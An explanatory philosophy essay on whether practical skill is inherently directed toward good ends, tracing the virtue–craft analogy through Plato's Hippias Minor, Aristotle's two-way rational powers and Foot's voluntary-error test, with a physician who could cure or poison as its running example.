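# Virtue and skill: does competence have a built-in direction toward good ends?

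## What do "virtue", "skill" and "direction toward good ends" mean?

Philosophers have compared moral virtue with practical skill since Plato's dialogues in the fourth century BC. A just person and a good carpenter both seem to know what they are doing, and both reliably get it right. A well-known difficulty with the comparison is that a skilled person can apparently put her skill to bad use, whereas it sounds wrong to say that someone used her justice to commit an injustice. Skill may have some orientation toward good ends that is easy to miss, or the orientation may have to come from something else in the person. Ancient, medieval and present-day writers disagree about this, partly because the main words in the dispute have more than one meaning.

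A physician treating a man for a serious infection knows which drug will clear it and at what dose. She also knows what dose of the same drug would stop his heart, how long that would take, and which signs another doctor would attribute to the illness. She could use this knowledge to cure him, or to poison him without anyone finding out. Plato's *Republic* contains a similar case. Socrates asks whether the person who best knows how to guard against a disease is also the best at passing it on unnoticed, and his companion Polemarchus thinks so.

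Suppose she poisons him. This seems to reveal no gap in her medical knowledge. She judged his condition correctly, chose the right dose for her purpose and predicted its effect, and a worse doctor might have failed or left evidence. But it reveals a great deal about her as a person, since she was willing to murder a patient who trusted her.

### Skill and craft

A skill is a learned ability to bring about a kind of result reliably and flexibly. A skilled driver can park an unfamiliar car on a hill in the rain, while someone who can park only one car in one garage has a routine. Reliability matters because people can also get good results by luck. Aristotle gives the example of grammar, which Echeñique (2018) discusses at length in *Another Dissimilarity between Moral Virtue and Skills*. A person may produce a correct sentence by chance or because somebody prompted him, but he counts as literate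 only when the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar.

"Craft" translates the Greek *technē*, a teachable skill based on understanding, so the person who has it can explain what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* lists medicine, weaving, generalship, arithmetic and sorcery among the crafts in Plato's dialogues. Plato contrasts craft with *empeiria*, a knack that comes from experience alone. A baker who makes good loaves but doesn't know why the dough failed on a cold morning has a knack. She would be closer to having a craft if she could explain the failure and correct for it.

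Plato's own illustration, in the *Laws*, is a pair of doctors. The doctor who treats slaves works from experience and cannot give an account of his procedures. The doctor who treats free citizens explains the treatment to them, partly to win their cooperation, and the other doctor laughs at him for behaving as though he wanted to turn them into doctors. Medicine is Plato's most common example, and Birondo notes in *Aristotle and Expertise* that it is Aristotle's favourite too.

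### Virtue in the wide and the narrow sense

"Virtue" translates *aretē*, which also means excellence and applies to much more than morals. *Ancient Ethical Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of a horse and a knife. A kitchen knife's *aretē* would presumably be sharpness and balance. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates gives the general rule that anything with a job that it alone can do, or that it does best, has an excellence by which it does that job well. An eye's job is to see, and a blind eye lacks the excellence that job requires. The standard varies with the kind of thing, and Socrates remarks that a horse that is harmed becomes worse by the standard for horses, not the one for dogs.

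In the narrow sense, a virtue is an excellence of character, such as justice, courage or moderation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes justice as a settled disposition to act so that each person receives what they are due. This includes knowing how to bring that about in a particular situation and valuing the result for its own sake. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because her employer has installed a camera is not yet just, even if she does what a just person would do every day for years.

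The two senses of "virtue" are easy to confuse, but the dispute over virtue and skill concerns the narrow one. In the wide sense, competence at medicine is the excellence of a physician, so skill is a kind of virtue by definition.

### Capacity, disposition, end and good use

A capacity is what an agent can do if she chooses, while a disposition is what she tends to do, and it includes her motivation. Birondo gives the example of an unfaithful husband who protests that he could be faithful if only he wanted to. He is claiming a capacity, but his wife presumably wants to know about his disposition. Similarly, a physician has the capacity both to cure and to poison, and neither capacity determines what she will do.

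Aristotle draws this distinction between skill and virtue. Echeñique reports that, for Aristotle, a doctor can use the same knowledge to cure or to kill, whereas a virtue disposes a person to act and feel well and not badly. But Aristotle's word for a disposition, *hexis*, is broader than the English term as defined here, because he also calls craft a *hexis*, one concerned with making things.

Aristotle also contrasts how we judge the results of craft and virtue. A well-built house is a good house, whoever built it and for whatever reason. But an act is *justly done* only if the agent also knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character. Of these conditions, Aristotle says, only knowledge matters for having a craft. So the shopkeeper can give the correct change without exercising justice.

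An end is the purpose for which someone does something. When a person walks to the shop to get milk, the end is getting the milk. Aristotle's examples are health for medicine, a ship for shipbuilding and victory for generalship, which are all results separate from the activity. Other activities have no further product, as when someone plays the flute simply for the sake of playing it.

A craftsman also reasons backward from the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Aristotle's *Metaphysics* in which a physician starts from an understanding of what health is. To be healthy, her patient's body needs a certain evenness, and for that it needs warmth. She continues in this way until she reaches something she can do at once, then carries out the steps in the opposite order. Her personal end may differ from the end of medicine, since she may be treating the patient to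 earn a fee or because he is her brother.

Good use means exercising an ability for ends that are good all things considered, which is different from performing well by the ability's own standard. A locksmith makes good use of his skill when he opens a door for a tenant who has lost her keys. If he opens the same door just as neatly for a burglar, his work on the lock is no worse, but he has made bad use of his skill.

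### Three meanings of "built-in direction"

The claim that competence has a built-in direction may be a fairly modest one about success. Describing a skill requires saying what counts as doing it well, such as hitting the target in archery or winning the game in chess. A person who has learned chess can tell a strong move from a blunder, and her practice has mostly consisted of learning to make fewer blunders. It seems hard to deny that skill has a direction toward success by the activity's own standard. But the same is true of picking pockets, so we can infer little about good ends from this claim alone.

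A more demanding claim is that competence has a direction toward the good of the person or thing served. A nurse looks after patients and a gardener looks after plants, so the good of the patients and plants may seem to be part of what nursing and gardening are. In Plato's *Gorgias*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates distinguishes a craft from a mere knack partly by its concern for the welfare of its object. In the *Republic* he defends the claim against Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric who holds that justice is whatever benefits the stronger. Thrasymachus grudgingly concedes that a physician, so far as she is a physician, prescribes for her patient's advantage and not her own. He then objects that shepherds fatten their sheep for the benefit of their masters and themselves. The claim also fits some skills better than others, since playing chess and calculating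 do not involve looking after anyone or anything.

The most ambitious claim is that competence has a direction toward what is good all things considered, taking into account the interests of everyone affected. People ordinarily expect justice to have this direction. What is good all things considered can differ from what is good for the person served. Suppose the physician treats a gang leader so that he will be fit for an armed robbery next week, and she will get a share of the money. The treatment succeeds by the standard of medicine, and it restores the patient's health, which is the good that medicine can offer him. But it is a bad use of her ability, and more skilful treatment would only have made him fit for the robbery sooner.

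The poisoning is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the standard of medicine is. If the standard is control over the condition of the body, she succeeded, since she meant the dose to be fatal and it was. If the standard is health, she deliberately used her medical knowledge to fail by medicine's own standard. Some philosophers would add that she was not acting as a physician at all when she poisoned him. On any of these descriptions, her medical knowledge did not by itself turn her toward a good end, though some other kind of knowledge might have.

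The closest modern term for this feature of the physician's knowledge is "dual use", which describes knowledge, training or tools that can serve harmful ends as well as beneficial ones. A drug handbook is dual use because a reader who looks up the safe dose also learns which doses are dangerous.

### Why the Greeks compared virtue with craft

According to Birondo, the analogy between virtue and craft fascinated Aristotle's contemporaries and immediate predecessors, and some philosophers still defend a version of it. A case like the poisoner may cast doubt on craft as a model for virtue.

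People acquire both virtues and skills by practice. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts virtue with the senses. People have the power of sight before they use it, but they become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre. In the same way, he says, they become just by doing just actions and courageous by doing courageous ones. Practice does not guarantee a good result in either case. Playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones, which is why learners need teachers, and people who repeatedly give in to fear when facing danger become cowards.

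Knowledge is the second point of likeness, and for Plato probably the more important one. Annas, in *Virtue as a Skill* (1995), argues that ancient writers made the comparison because they were interested in the intellectual structure of a skill, not because they saw virtue as unreflective habit. A skilled person grasps the principles of the field and can justify a particular action when asked. A virtuous person should likewise be able to say why returning a borrowed weapon is usually just, and why it is not just when the owner has since gone mad, which is Socrates' example in the *Republic*. A list of approved actions would not be enough, just as a list of effective treatments would not make someone a physician, since she would still have to know when each was appropriate.

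Virtue and skill also both show in reliable performance. The University of Toronto's *Rachel Barney Gives 2024 Tanner Lectures at Berkeley* (2024) summarises the craft model as the idea that a good person's virtue and an expert ruler's wisdom are, or could become, skilled practices as reliable as shoemaking. *Technê As a Model for Virtue in Plato* (Barney, 2021) argues that a craft offers a small and well-understood model of the general practical rationality that virtue would require. Part of the appeal of a humble example like shoemaking was that it is easier to see what a shoemaker knows than what a just person knows. Barney also counts a disinterested orientation to an end among the features that made craft a useful model, so on her reading the comparison was partly about motivation from the start.

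Comparing virtue to a craft also raised the hope that virtue could be taught, since one person can teach a craft to another. Some of the sophists, the paid teachers of Plato's time, claimed expertise on virtue, and Socrates questioned their claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* notes an awkwardness in his position, since he sometimes treats virtue as analogous to craft but strongly doubts that anyone can teach it.

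The comparison causes trouble almost as soon as Plato uses it. After Polemarchus agrees about the disease, Socrates adds that a good guardian of an army is also good at stealing a march on the enemy, and that in general anyone skilled at guarding a thing is also skilled at stealing it. Polemarchus has already said that the just man is the best partner for keeping money safe, so it seems to follow that the just man is an expert at stealing money. Polemarchus does not want to call him a kind of thief, and admits that he no longer knows what he meant.

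## Is someone who does wrong on purpose better than someone who does it by mistake?

Polemarchus could not accept that a just man is also an expert thief. A similar conclusion, and a more shocking one, comes up in Plato's *Hippias Minor* (in Fowler's 1926 translation). In this short dialogue Socrates argues that a person who does wrong on purpose is better than one who does it by mistake. A few nineteenth-century scholars denied that Plato wrote the work at all. But Aristotle mentions and discusses it, so this is difficult to maintain, as Weiss (1981), in *Ὁ Ἀγαθός as Ὁ Δυνατός in the Hippias Minor*, points out. (The Greek in her title means "the good man as the capable man".)

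### The expert liar

Hippias, a sophist, has just given a public speech on Homer. He says that since he began competing at Olympia he has never met anyone better than himself at anything, and he once went there wearing only things he had made, including his ring and sandals. Socrates asks him whether Achilles or Odysseus is the better man. Hippias prefers Achilles, because Homer portrayed him as truthful and simple, and Odysseus as wily and false. He thinks the truthful man and the false man are complete opposites.

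Socrates begins by getting Hippias to agree that false people, unlike sick people, are capable. They have the power to deceive, and they are intelligent about it. For Socrates, a person has the power to do something if he can do it whenever he wishes, barring illness and the like. Hippias, for example, has the power to write Socrates' name.

Socrates then turns to arithmetic, one of Hippias' many subjects. Suppose someone asks what three times seven hundred is. Hippias can answer 2,100 every time if he wants to tell the truth, and give a wrong answer every time if he wants to lie. Someone who cannot multiply might try to lie and give the right answer by accident. So the expert has the most power to speak both truly and falsely about numbers.

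Socrates' point holds for lies that have to be convincing. An accountant who wants the total to be wrong by an amount nobody will notice has to know the right total first. If the lie doesn't have to be convincing, someone who cannot multiply could answer "four" and almost certainly be wrong.

Socrates says the same about geometry and astronomy, and challenges Hippias to name any branch of knowledge in which the truthful man and the false man are different people. Hippias cannot name one. It seems to follow that Achilles and Odysseus are not opposites.

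Hippias replies that Achilles speaks falsely in the *Iliad* against his will, whereas Odysseus lies by design. Achilles announces that he will sail home the next day and then makes no attempt to launch his ships, but Hippias says the army's misfortune forced him to stay and help. Socrates answers that Odysseus must then be the better man. Appalled, Hippias objects that people forgive someone who does wrong unknowingly, and that the laws are much more severe towards those who do it on purpose. Socrates admits that he keeps changing his mind about this, but says that at the moment the deliberate wrongdoers seem better to him.

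### From the slow runner to the just man

Socrates next gives examples. Running slowly is running badly, but someone who runs slowly on purpose, perhaps to keep a friend company, is a better runner than someone who cannot go faster. Someone who lets his opponent throw him is a better wrestler than someone who cannot prevent it. Hippias agrees, though he carefully adds "in running" after the first example.

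Hippias also agrees that he would rather have feet that limp when he chooses than feet that limp whether he likes it or not. Socrates gets the same answer about eyes, singing voices, rudders and horses, and about an archer who misses the target. In medicine, someone who harms a patient on purpose knows more than someone who does so by mistake, as when one physician poisons her patient and another gives the same dose because she misread the label.

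Then Socrates asks about our own souls. We want them to be as good as possible, so will they be better if they do wrong voluntarily or involuntarily? Hippias says it would be terrible if the voluntary wrongdoers were better. Socrates therefore offers an argument about justice in particular, which relies on the earlier examples. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Someone who performs badly on purpose is better at the activity than someone who performs badly by mistake.
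2. Justice is a power of the soul, or a kind of knowledge, or both.
3. So the more powerful and knowledgeable soul is more just, and it is also the better soul.
4. The more powerful and knowledgeable soul is more able to do both fine and shameful things.
5. So when the better soul does wrong it does so voluntarily, by its power and skill, while the bad soul does wrong involuntarily.
6. A good man is a man who has a good soul.
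7. So the man who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man.

Hippias says that he cannot agree. Socrates replies that he cannot agree with himself either, though the argument seems to leave them no choice.

### Which step is wrong?

Hippias does not say which step he rejects, but later readers have found fault with nearly all of them.

The most common complaint is that "better" changes meaning. In step 1 it means better at some activity, and by step 7 it seems to mean morally better. In the notes to her translation of *Hippias Minor*, Ruden accuses Plato of a trick that readers of ordinary English versions cannot see. The Greek word *agathos*, "good", usually meant noble, brave or skilful in Plato's time, and only rarely morally good. It also has more than one comparative form. Robert Hoerber thinks only one of these forms, *beltiōn*, has moral connotations, and that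 Plato mixes it with the other. Weiss objects that Socrates also applies *beltiōn* to instruments such as rudders, which presumably nobody thinks of as morally better or worse.

Rosamond Sprague makes a related objection to the last two steps. A good runner is good at running, she says, but Socrates has not said what a good man is good at, apart from being a man. Weiss answers that he has, because the argument is about justice. On her reading, the good man is simply the man skilled at justice, just as the false man earlier in the dialogue is the man skilled at lying. This makes the reasoning valid and the conclusion less alarming than it sounds.

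I think this makes the conclusion too tame, and Robin Waterfield has made a similar objection, which

Stefou reports in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?* (2012) that if Socrates were talking only about ability, he would have shown that a person who can lie is better than one who cannot. But Socrates seems to mean that someone who actually uses a talent for deceit is better than someone who does not, and Waterfield finds this as unacceptable as Hippias does.

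The word "voluntarily" in step 5 may also have two meanings. John Mulhern, whose view Weiss summarises, distinguishes what a person is able to do from what the person normally wishes to do. Someone who is able to do wrong may well be more capable than someone who isn't, but a person who normally wishes to do wrong is probably not better in any sense that Hippias cares about.

Gregory Vlastos thinks the problem lies in step 2, which treats justice as a power or a craft. In his view, Plato had not yet separated superior skill from superior character, as Aristotle later did. If justice is a settled disposition to act justly, being more able to do both right and wrong does not make a soul more just, and step 3 no longer follows.

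Step 2 looks like the weakest premise, since it leaves out what a just person wants. But Plato may not have meant his readers to reject it. Hannan (2021), in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, observes that Socrates proposes it and that he and Hippias both accept it at once. If Plato wanted to refute this account of justice, having Hippias propose it would have made more sense.

### What was Plato trying to show?

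Many readers take the dialogue as a refutation of the comparison between virtue and craft. On this reading, Plato assumes that justice works like archery, derives an absurd conclusion, and leaves the reader to reject the assumption. Theodor Gomperz similarly reads the arithmetic example as showing that action involves choosing ends as well as having knowledge. This moral is sensible, but Socrates never draws it. He ends by saying that he goes back and forth on the question, which would be odd if the dialogue were meant as a refutation.

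Other readers focus on the words "if there be such a man". Socrates maintains elsewhere that no one does wrong willingly, and if that is true, there is no such man. The conclusion would then be harmless, because it would apply to no actual person.

Stefou defends a version of this reading. He argues that knowledge of what is good produces a wish for the good, and that this wish determines which powers a person uses. On his view, a just man knows how to act unjustly but never does, because he does not want to. Stefou says the same of the good runner, whose knowledge of what is good in a race leads him to choose only the good. This seems wrong about running, since people do lose races on purpose, and Socrates' first example depends on it. If knowledge of running does not stop a good runner from running slowly, Stefou needs a further reason why knowledge of justice would stop a just man from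 acting unjustly.

Hannan thinks most interpreters have the order of reasoning backwards. They assume Socrates already believes that no one does wrong willingly, and they use this belief to explain away his conclusion. She argues that the conversation gives him a reason to adopt the belief. Socrates and Hippias agree more than they seem to. Both accept that in many activities the person who fails on purpose is better, that the most knowledgeable and powerful person in a field is the best in it, and that justice is a power or knowledge. Socrates also takes seriously Hippias' remark that people are more lenient towards involuntary injustice. These claims are consistent, but they need some explanation of why justice is special. If no one does injustice voluntarily, both men can keep everything they have agreed to.

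Hannan also cites two other dialogues that scholars usually consider early. In the *Apology*, Socrates tells the court that if he corrupts the young involuntarily, the law calls for private instruction, not a trial. This suggests that trials are for voluntary wrongdoers, an odd thing to say if he already thought there were none. In the *Crito*, he asks whether one must never do wrong voluntarily. Hannan compares this to a rule against bench-pressing a Boeing 737, since there is little point in forbidding what nobody can do.

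Hannan also has to explain why the law punishes what people ordinarily call deliberate injustice. In her example, two customers leave a restaurant without paying. One believes she has already paid, while the other knows she hasn't. Hannan suggests that both act from ignorance, but the second is ignorant of what justice requires, which is more serious and so may deserve a harsher response. This preserves Hippias' point about the law, though a customer who sneaks out by the back door often seems to know that she is acting unjustly.

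Hannan's account fits the ending of the *Hippias Minor* better than the other readings because it explains why Socrates is still undecided. But on this account, Socrates needs a kind of knowledge that rules out deliberate misuse, and the dialogue doesn't provide one.

*Being Good at Being Bad* (2022), a chapter in *The Cambridge Companion to Plato*, defends the argument more directly. It claims that in every activity that can go well or badly, people who break the norms intentionally are better at it than people who break them by accident. Socrates has recognized this common feature, so he is not relying uncritically on the comparison with crafts. An expert archer can make sure she misses, while a novice who tries to miss may hit the target. The chapter holds that the same is true of justice, so the expert in justice is the one with the power to act unjustly on purpose. On this reading, Socrates'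 ethics is about having the power of virtue, not exercising it.

The *Crito* offers some support for this, where Socrates wishes that ordinary people could do the greatest evils, since they could then also do the greatest good. But if justice is only a power, a judge could have it in full and still sell every verdict to the highest bidder. Knowing that a candidate was just would then not help someone choosing a judge to predict what she would do.

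### Aristotle's replies

In the *Metaphysics* (Book Δ, chapter 29), Aristotle criticises the argument because, as Stefou reports, "false" can refer either to a capacity or to a disposition that leads to intentional action. Hippias can give false answers about arithmetic whenever he likes, but this does not make him a false man. Charles Kahn describes the mistake as treating a necessary condition as a sufficient one, because a liar must be able to lie but must also want to.

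Aristotle also attacks the example of the limp. Someone who limps on purpose is better off than someone who cannot help limping, but only because "limping" here means imitating a limp. A man who deliberately made himself lame would presumably be worse than one who became lame by accident, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of character.

The objection is a good one, because the runner, the wrestler and the archer in Socrates' examples all keep their ability when they fail on purpose. Deliberate wrongdoing may instead change the person who does it, especially if Aristotle is right that people become unjust by acting unjustly. A man who cheats his customers every day for a year is actually dishonest rather than imitating someone who is.

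In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book VI, chapter 5), Aristotle uses the contrast between willing and unwilling error to argue that practical wisdom, which is excellence in deliberating about how to live and act well as a whole, is a virtue and not a craft. He says that in a craft the person who errs willingly is preferable, but in practical wisdom, as in the virtues, the reverse is true. In another English translation, he says only that voluntary error in a craft is "not so bad" as involuntary error. This weaker claim is perhaps easier to accept, since a carpenter who ruins a table on purpose has still ruined it.

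Aristotle gives two more signs of the difference in the same passage. A craft can be practised well or badly, so it allows for excellence, but practical wisdom is already an excellence and has no further excellence of its own. People can also forget something that is purely a matter of reasoning, but they do not forget practical wisdom.

### The voluntary-error test

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle describes a clown who trips and tumbles on purpose, and whose skill consists partly in doing it well. Philippa Foot gave the contrast between skill and virtue its best-known modern form in her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978). In her example, a person deliberately misspells a word, perhaps on a blackboard to illustrate a point, and the mistake is no evidence that he spells badly. But someone who acts unjustly cannot defend his character by explaining that he did it on purpose. Foot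 concludes that a virtue is not a mere capacity, because it has to involve the will.

The test is whether deliberately falling short of the standard for a trait, when one could have met it, counts against having the trait. It does not for a skill, but it seems to for a virtue.

Socrates and Aristotle ask whether deliberate or accidental failure is preferable. A slightly different question is whether a failure is evidence against a person's skill or virtue. Suppose a shopkeeper gives a customer too little change. If she miscounted, the mistake may be evidence against her arithmetic, but it is little evidence about whether she is just. If she kept the money on purpose, the act is strong evidence against her justice and none against her arithmetic. It does not prove that she is unjust, since people with generally good characters sometimes do things they are ashamed of.

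The condition that she could have met the standard is important. A beginner at archery can miss on purpose by shooting at the ground, but this does not make him a better archer than someone who aims at the target and misses. So step 1 of Socrates' argument is false as it stands, because failing on purpose is compatible with being skilled but does not show that a person is skilled.

An example of a just person who errs voluntarily must also involve an act that is actually unjust. A man who refuses to return a borrowed weapon to an owner who has gone mad breaks the usual rule on purpose, but he does nothing unjust, so his case differs from that of the teacher at the blackboard. The teacher's word is still misspelled even though he had a good reason to misspell it, whereas a good enough reason for keeping the weapon means that keeping it was not unjust.

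This difference may explain the test's results. The standard for spelling is narrow, so a person can fall short of it for the sake of something more important. Justice leaves less room for this. Mary Whitlock Blundell, whom Stefou quotes, says that justice, like any other craft, has internal goals, but that these are the goals of morality itself, so nobody can use it badly for immoral goals outside its sphere.

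If justice were only the ability to act justly, a deliberate injustice would not count against being just, in the same way that a deliberate misspelling does not count against the ability to spell. But a deliberate injustice does count against being just, so justice is not only an ability. This argument against treating virtue as a mere capacity is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny that deliberate injustice counts against being just. *Being Good at Being Bad* seems to attribute something like this denial to Socrates, but the example of the corrupt judge shows how hard it is to accept.

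A sceptic might say that the test shows only how we use words. "Skilled" describes what a person can do, while "virtuous" also judges her will, so when she fails on purpose, we withdraw only "virtuous". Some expressions, such as "good surgeon", fall in between. If a surgeon takes a bribe to botch an operation, her colleagues may still call her highly skilled, but few of them would recommend her as a good surgeon, even though her ability hasn't changed.

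The sceptic is right that the test does not show virtue and skill to be entirely different. An accountant might be excellent at working out what each of his partners is owed, and use this ability to calculate how much he can steal from each of them without being caught. A just person in his position would need the same ability. In the test, it would behave like spelling, since his thefts would not count against it. But he lacks any concern that his partners get what they are owed. Justice may consist of a skill together with this concern, and the test would still give the same result.

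Some skills might even include a concern of this kind, in which case a virtue could be a skill after all. Stichter and Dougherty, two recent writers on virtue and skill, have each offered an answer to the test. Courage may be a harder case than justice, since Foot herself discusses a murderer whose crime seems to take courage. But for justice, at least, the sceptic's point about words does not remove the difference between the accountant and an honest colleague with the same ability, and his partners would want to know about that difference before they let him keep the books.

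## Why is the knowledge that heals also the knowledge that harms?

The dishonest accountant can steal the right amount from each partner because he knows exactly how much belongs to each of them. In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates gives many examples of expertise that can be used well or badly, but the dialogue doesn't explain why. Aristotle offers an explanation in *Metaphysics* Θ.2 (the second chapter of the ninth book), using medicine as his example.

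### Heat and medicine

Aristotle uses "power" to mean a source of change in something else, such as a fire's power to heat a pot of water or a physician's power to heal a patient (even if the patient is herself). He thinks a power without reason has only one kind of effect, so something hot can only heat. A craft is a power that involves reason, and it can produce either of two contrary results, as medicine can produce health or disease. Philosophers call this a two-way power.

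Aristotle explains that a craft is a form of knowledge, and that this knowledge depends on an account (*logos*) of what the craft produces. The account of a thing also reveals its absence. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, illustrates this with an ancient theory that health is a due balance of hot and wet elements in a living body. Anyone who understands the theory can work out that disease is a lack of this balance in a living body, without learning a second theory. The words "in a living body" are important because a stone also lacks this balance but is not ill. Aristotle calls the absence of a feature in the kind of thing that could have it "privation".

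A physician has a description of health, which she can use either to produce health or to prevent it. Fire, by contrast, heats water by being hot, without any description of heat. If a physician's power worked the same way, she would have to be both healthy and diseased to be able to produce both conditions.

Aristotle's contrast may seem too sharp. He says that what is wholesome produces only health, but a drug, which has no account of anything, can clear an infection at one dose and stop the heart at another. He could answer that the drug's effect changes only when something else changes, such as the dose or the patient's condition. A physician, however, could either cure or kill the same patient with the same drugs and the same medical knowledge.

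### What decides the result?

A dry log catches fire when it touches a flame. In *Metaphysics* Θ.5, Aristotle argues that powers involving reason can't work this way. A physician's power covers both health and disease, so if it acted automatically, she would have to make a suitable patient healthy and ill at the same time as soon as they met. Since this is impossible, something other than the power must determine which result follows. Aristotle says it is desire or choice, and by "choice" he means a desire that results from deliberating about how to reach an end.

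Aristotle thinks that once a physician decisively wants one of the two contrary results, and the patient is present and in the right condition, she must produce it. Someone who wants both at once will not produce both, because nobody has the power to do so. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, concludes that such a power is two-way only in general. When a physician has decided to warm this patient now, with the means at hand, her power is a power to warm him and not to cool him.

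Grgić also points out that a doctor who decides to harm need not feel that she is choosing between harming and healing. If she wants revenge, she may conclude that a lethal drug is the best way to get it, without ever considering that she could use the same knowledge to heal. She chooses her medical knowledge as a means, as someone else might choose a knife.

A doctor can also do harm by doing nothing. Aristotle says that the absence of a ship's captain causes a shipwreck if his presence would have kept the ship safe. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* applies this to a doctor who withholds a medicine so that her patient will stay ill. She knows what to withhold because she has an account of health.

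Some present-day philosophers, including Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward, use "two-way power" differently, for the power to act or not to act, such as my power to raise my arm or leave it where it is. They also find this idea in Aristotle, but the *Philosophy* article argues that it is not among the powers he recognises in these chapters. The contraries in Θ.2 are health and disease, and a physician who isn't treating a patient because she is at lunch is not using her knowledge to produce either.

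Aristotle's argument shows that medical knowledge heals or harms only when combined with a desire, but it does not rule out that the desire depends on something the physician knows. She deliberates before she chooses, and another kind of knowledge, such as knowledge of how to live, might affect what she wants.

### Why justice is different

At the start of Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that everyone means by "justice" a state of character that makes people act justly and wish for what is just. He contrasts states of character with capacities and sciences. The same science deals with both of two contraries, but a state does not produce the results of its contrary. His example is health, meaning here a person's own condition and not what a physician knows about. Health makes a man walk as a healthy man would, not like an invalid.

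A just person can still understand injustice. Grgić observes that the virtuous person is the one who can explain why bad actions are bad. A just judge may understand very well how people disguise bribes, and she may need that knowledge to do her job. As far as knowledge goes, then, justice seems to cover both contraries, much as medicine does.

For Grgić, a craft and a virtue differ in what leads a person to use the knowledge. A craft is a body of knowledge, and a person uses it only when she has a separate desire to do so. The physician can lose her wish to cure the patient, acquire a wish to kill him, and keep all of her medical knowledge. A virtue already includes the wish for its end and governs the choice of means, so it needs no separate desire. If the judge comes to want bribes, she has lost part of her justice. This would also explain why failing on purpose counts against justice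 but not against medical skill.

The sceptic's point about words applies here too, because Aristotle ensures that justice leads only to just acts by including the right wish in its definition. That definition cannot show that anyone has such a stable wish, or how a person could acquire one.

### Is harm easier than benefit?

Suppose a patient is healthy if and only if he has a normal temperature, enough fluid and no infection. A physician who knows this can cure a patient who lacks all three conditions by securing all of them, and can harm a healthy patient by removing any one. She needs no new information about health to do harm, because the conditions she would remove are the same ones she would secure to cure him.

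Now suppose that each step she attempts, in either direction, has a 0.9 chance of success, and that the steps are independent, so the outcome of one makes no difference to the others. Her chance of curing the patient is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

A single attempt to remove one of the conditions succeeds 0.9 of the time, so it is already more likely to work than the cure. If she tries to remove all three, she does no harm only if every attempt fails. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

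1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.999

The numbers are illustrative and don't describe real treatments. They show that harm can be easier than benefit even for someone equally good at securing and removing each condition, because a cure requires every condition to be met and removing any one of them is enough to cause harm. The gap widens with more conditions. If health depended on ten, the chance of securing all ten would be about 0.35, while at least one of ten attempts at removal would almost certainly succeed.

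The result depends on how I set up the example, though. Most patients do not lack every condition of health at once. If this patient has only an infection, curing him takes one step and succeeds 90% of the time, which is no worse than a single attempt at harm. Bodies also have some protection against losing what they need. A person can live with one kidney, so someone who wanted to harm him through his kidneys would have to damage both. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success, both would succeed only 81% of the time.

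A harmful plan may also need several things to go right. A physician who wants to poison her patient undetected needs the dose to be fatal, the death to look like a result of the illness, and her colleagues not to become suspicious. If each has an independent 0.9 chance, her plan succeeds 0.729 of the time, as often as the cure. A particular harm may therefore be as hard to bring about as a particular benefit, even though it is easy in the example to cause harm of some kind.

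This helps with an objection that Grgić considers. Anyone can harm a patient by giving him the wrong drugs, so it is unclear why the ability to harm should belong to medicine. He notes that an untrained person can likewise easily build a house that nobody can live in. He answers that without knowledge of what a house is and how to build one, success and failure would both be a matter of luck.

This answer seems too strong. I know very little about building, but I could make a house unusable by leaving off the roof. An expert can control how the thing fails. A builder could make a roof that looks sound and collapses in the first heavy snow, and a physician can choose a dose that will kill her patient next week rather than tonight. Someone without medical knowledge can still harm people, but could cause some kinds of harm only by luck.

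### Is the priority of health a direction toward the good?

Aristotle says that medicine is knowledge of health in its own right and of disease only incidentally, because physicians understand disease by negating health. The physician's knowledge might therefore itself seem directed toward the good, even if her desires can overrule that direction.

*Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* explains the asymmetry by what Aristotle calls priority in account. One thing is prior in account to another if the definition of the second mentions the first, but not the other way round. Disease is defined as a lack of health, but the definition of health does not mention disease, because health is a single state, while a body can fall short of it in countless ways. In the example with three conditions, each condition can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. One is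 health, and the other seven have nothing in common except that each lacks something health requires.

On this account, the asymmetry lies in the order of explanation, not in people's motives. People may well have developed medicine because they wanted to be healthy, but the article argues that Aristotle's point is deeper. He finds the same order where nothing good seems to be at stake. Things are equal if they are one in quantity and unequal if they are not, so inequality is defined by reference to equality. A tailor who understands this has no general reason to prefer equal lengths of cloth. He will want equal lengths for the sleeves of a coat, but unequal ones if his customer has one arm shorter than the other.

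The same order can even favour a bad result. A forger needs to understand what makes a signature convincing, which lets him recognise how an unconvincing one falls short. By Aristotle's reasoning, his knowledge would be of convincing forgeries in its own right and of failed ones only incidentally, but this hardly directs him toward the good.

Aristotle might have been less willing to separate explanation from value. The Pythagoreans arranged contraries in two columns, with limit, unity and good on one side and the unlimited, plurality and bad on the other. Aristotle rejects their view that these contraries are the first principles of things, but he accepts that contraries come in positive and negative pairs. If goodness generally goes with unity, what comes first in explanation will often be good. But a physician can understand that disease is only a lack of health and still want her patient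 to be ill.

Grgić's reading gives medicine a stronger direction toward healing. Aristotle holds that we deliberate about means and not about ends, so a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Grgić infers that a doctor who deliberately prescribes the wrong drug is not acting as a doctor, but perhaps as an enemy or as the patient's heir. He also says that a doctor can produce disease because she can produce health, and not the reverse, so he denies that medicine is "genuinely" two-sided. A single power to raise and lower one's arm would be two-sided in this sense, because neither ability would explain the other.

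This may be right about what it is to act as a doctor. But a doctor also has other roles, and in any of them she can deliberate about whether to heal. If she is a patient's heir and poisons him for the inheritance, the fact that she was not acting as a doctor does not protect him.

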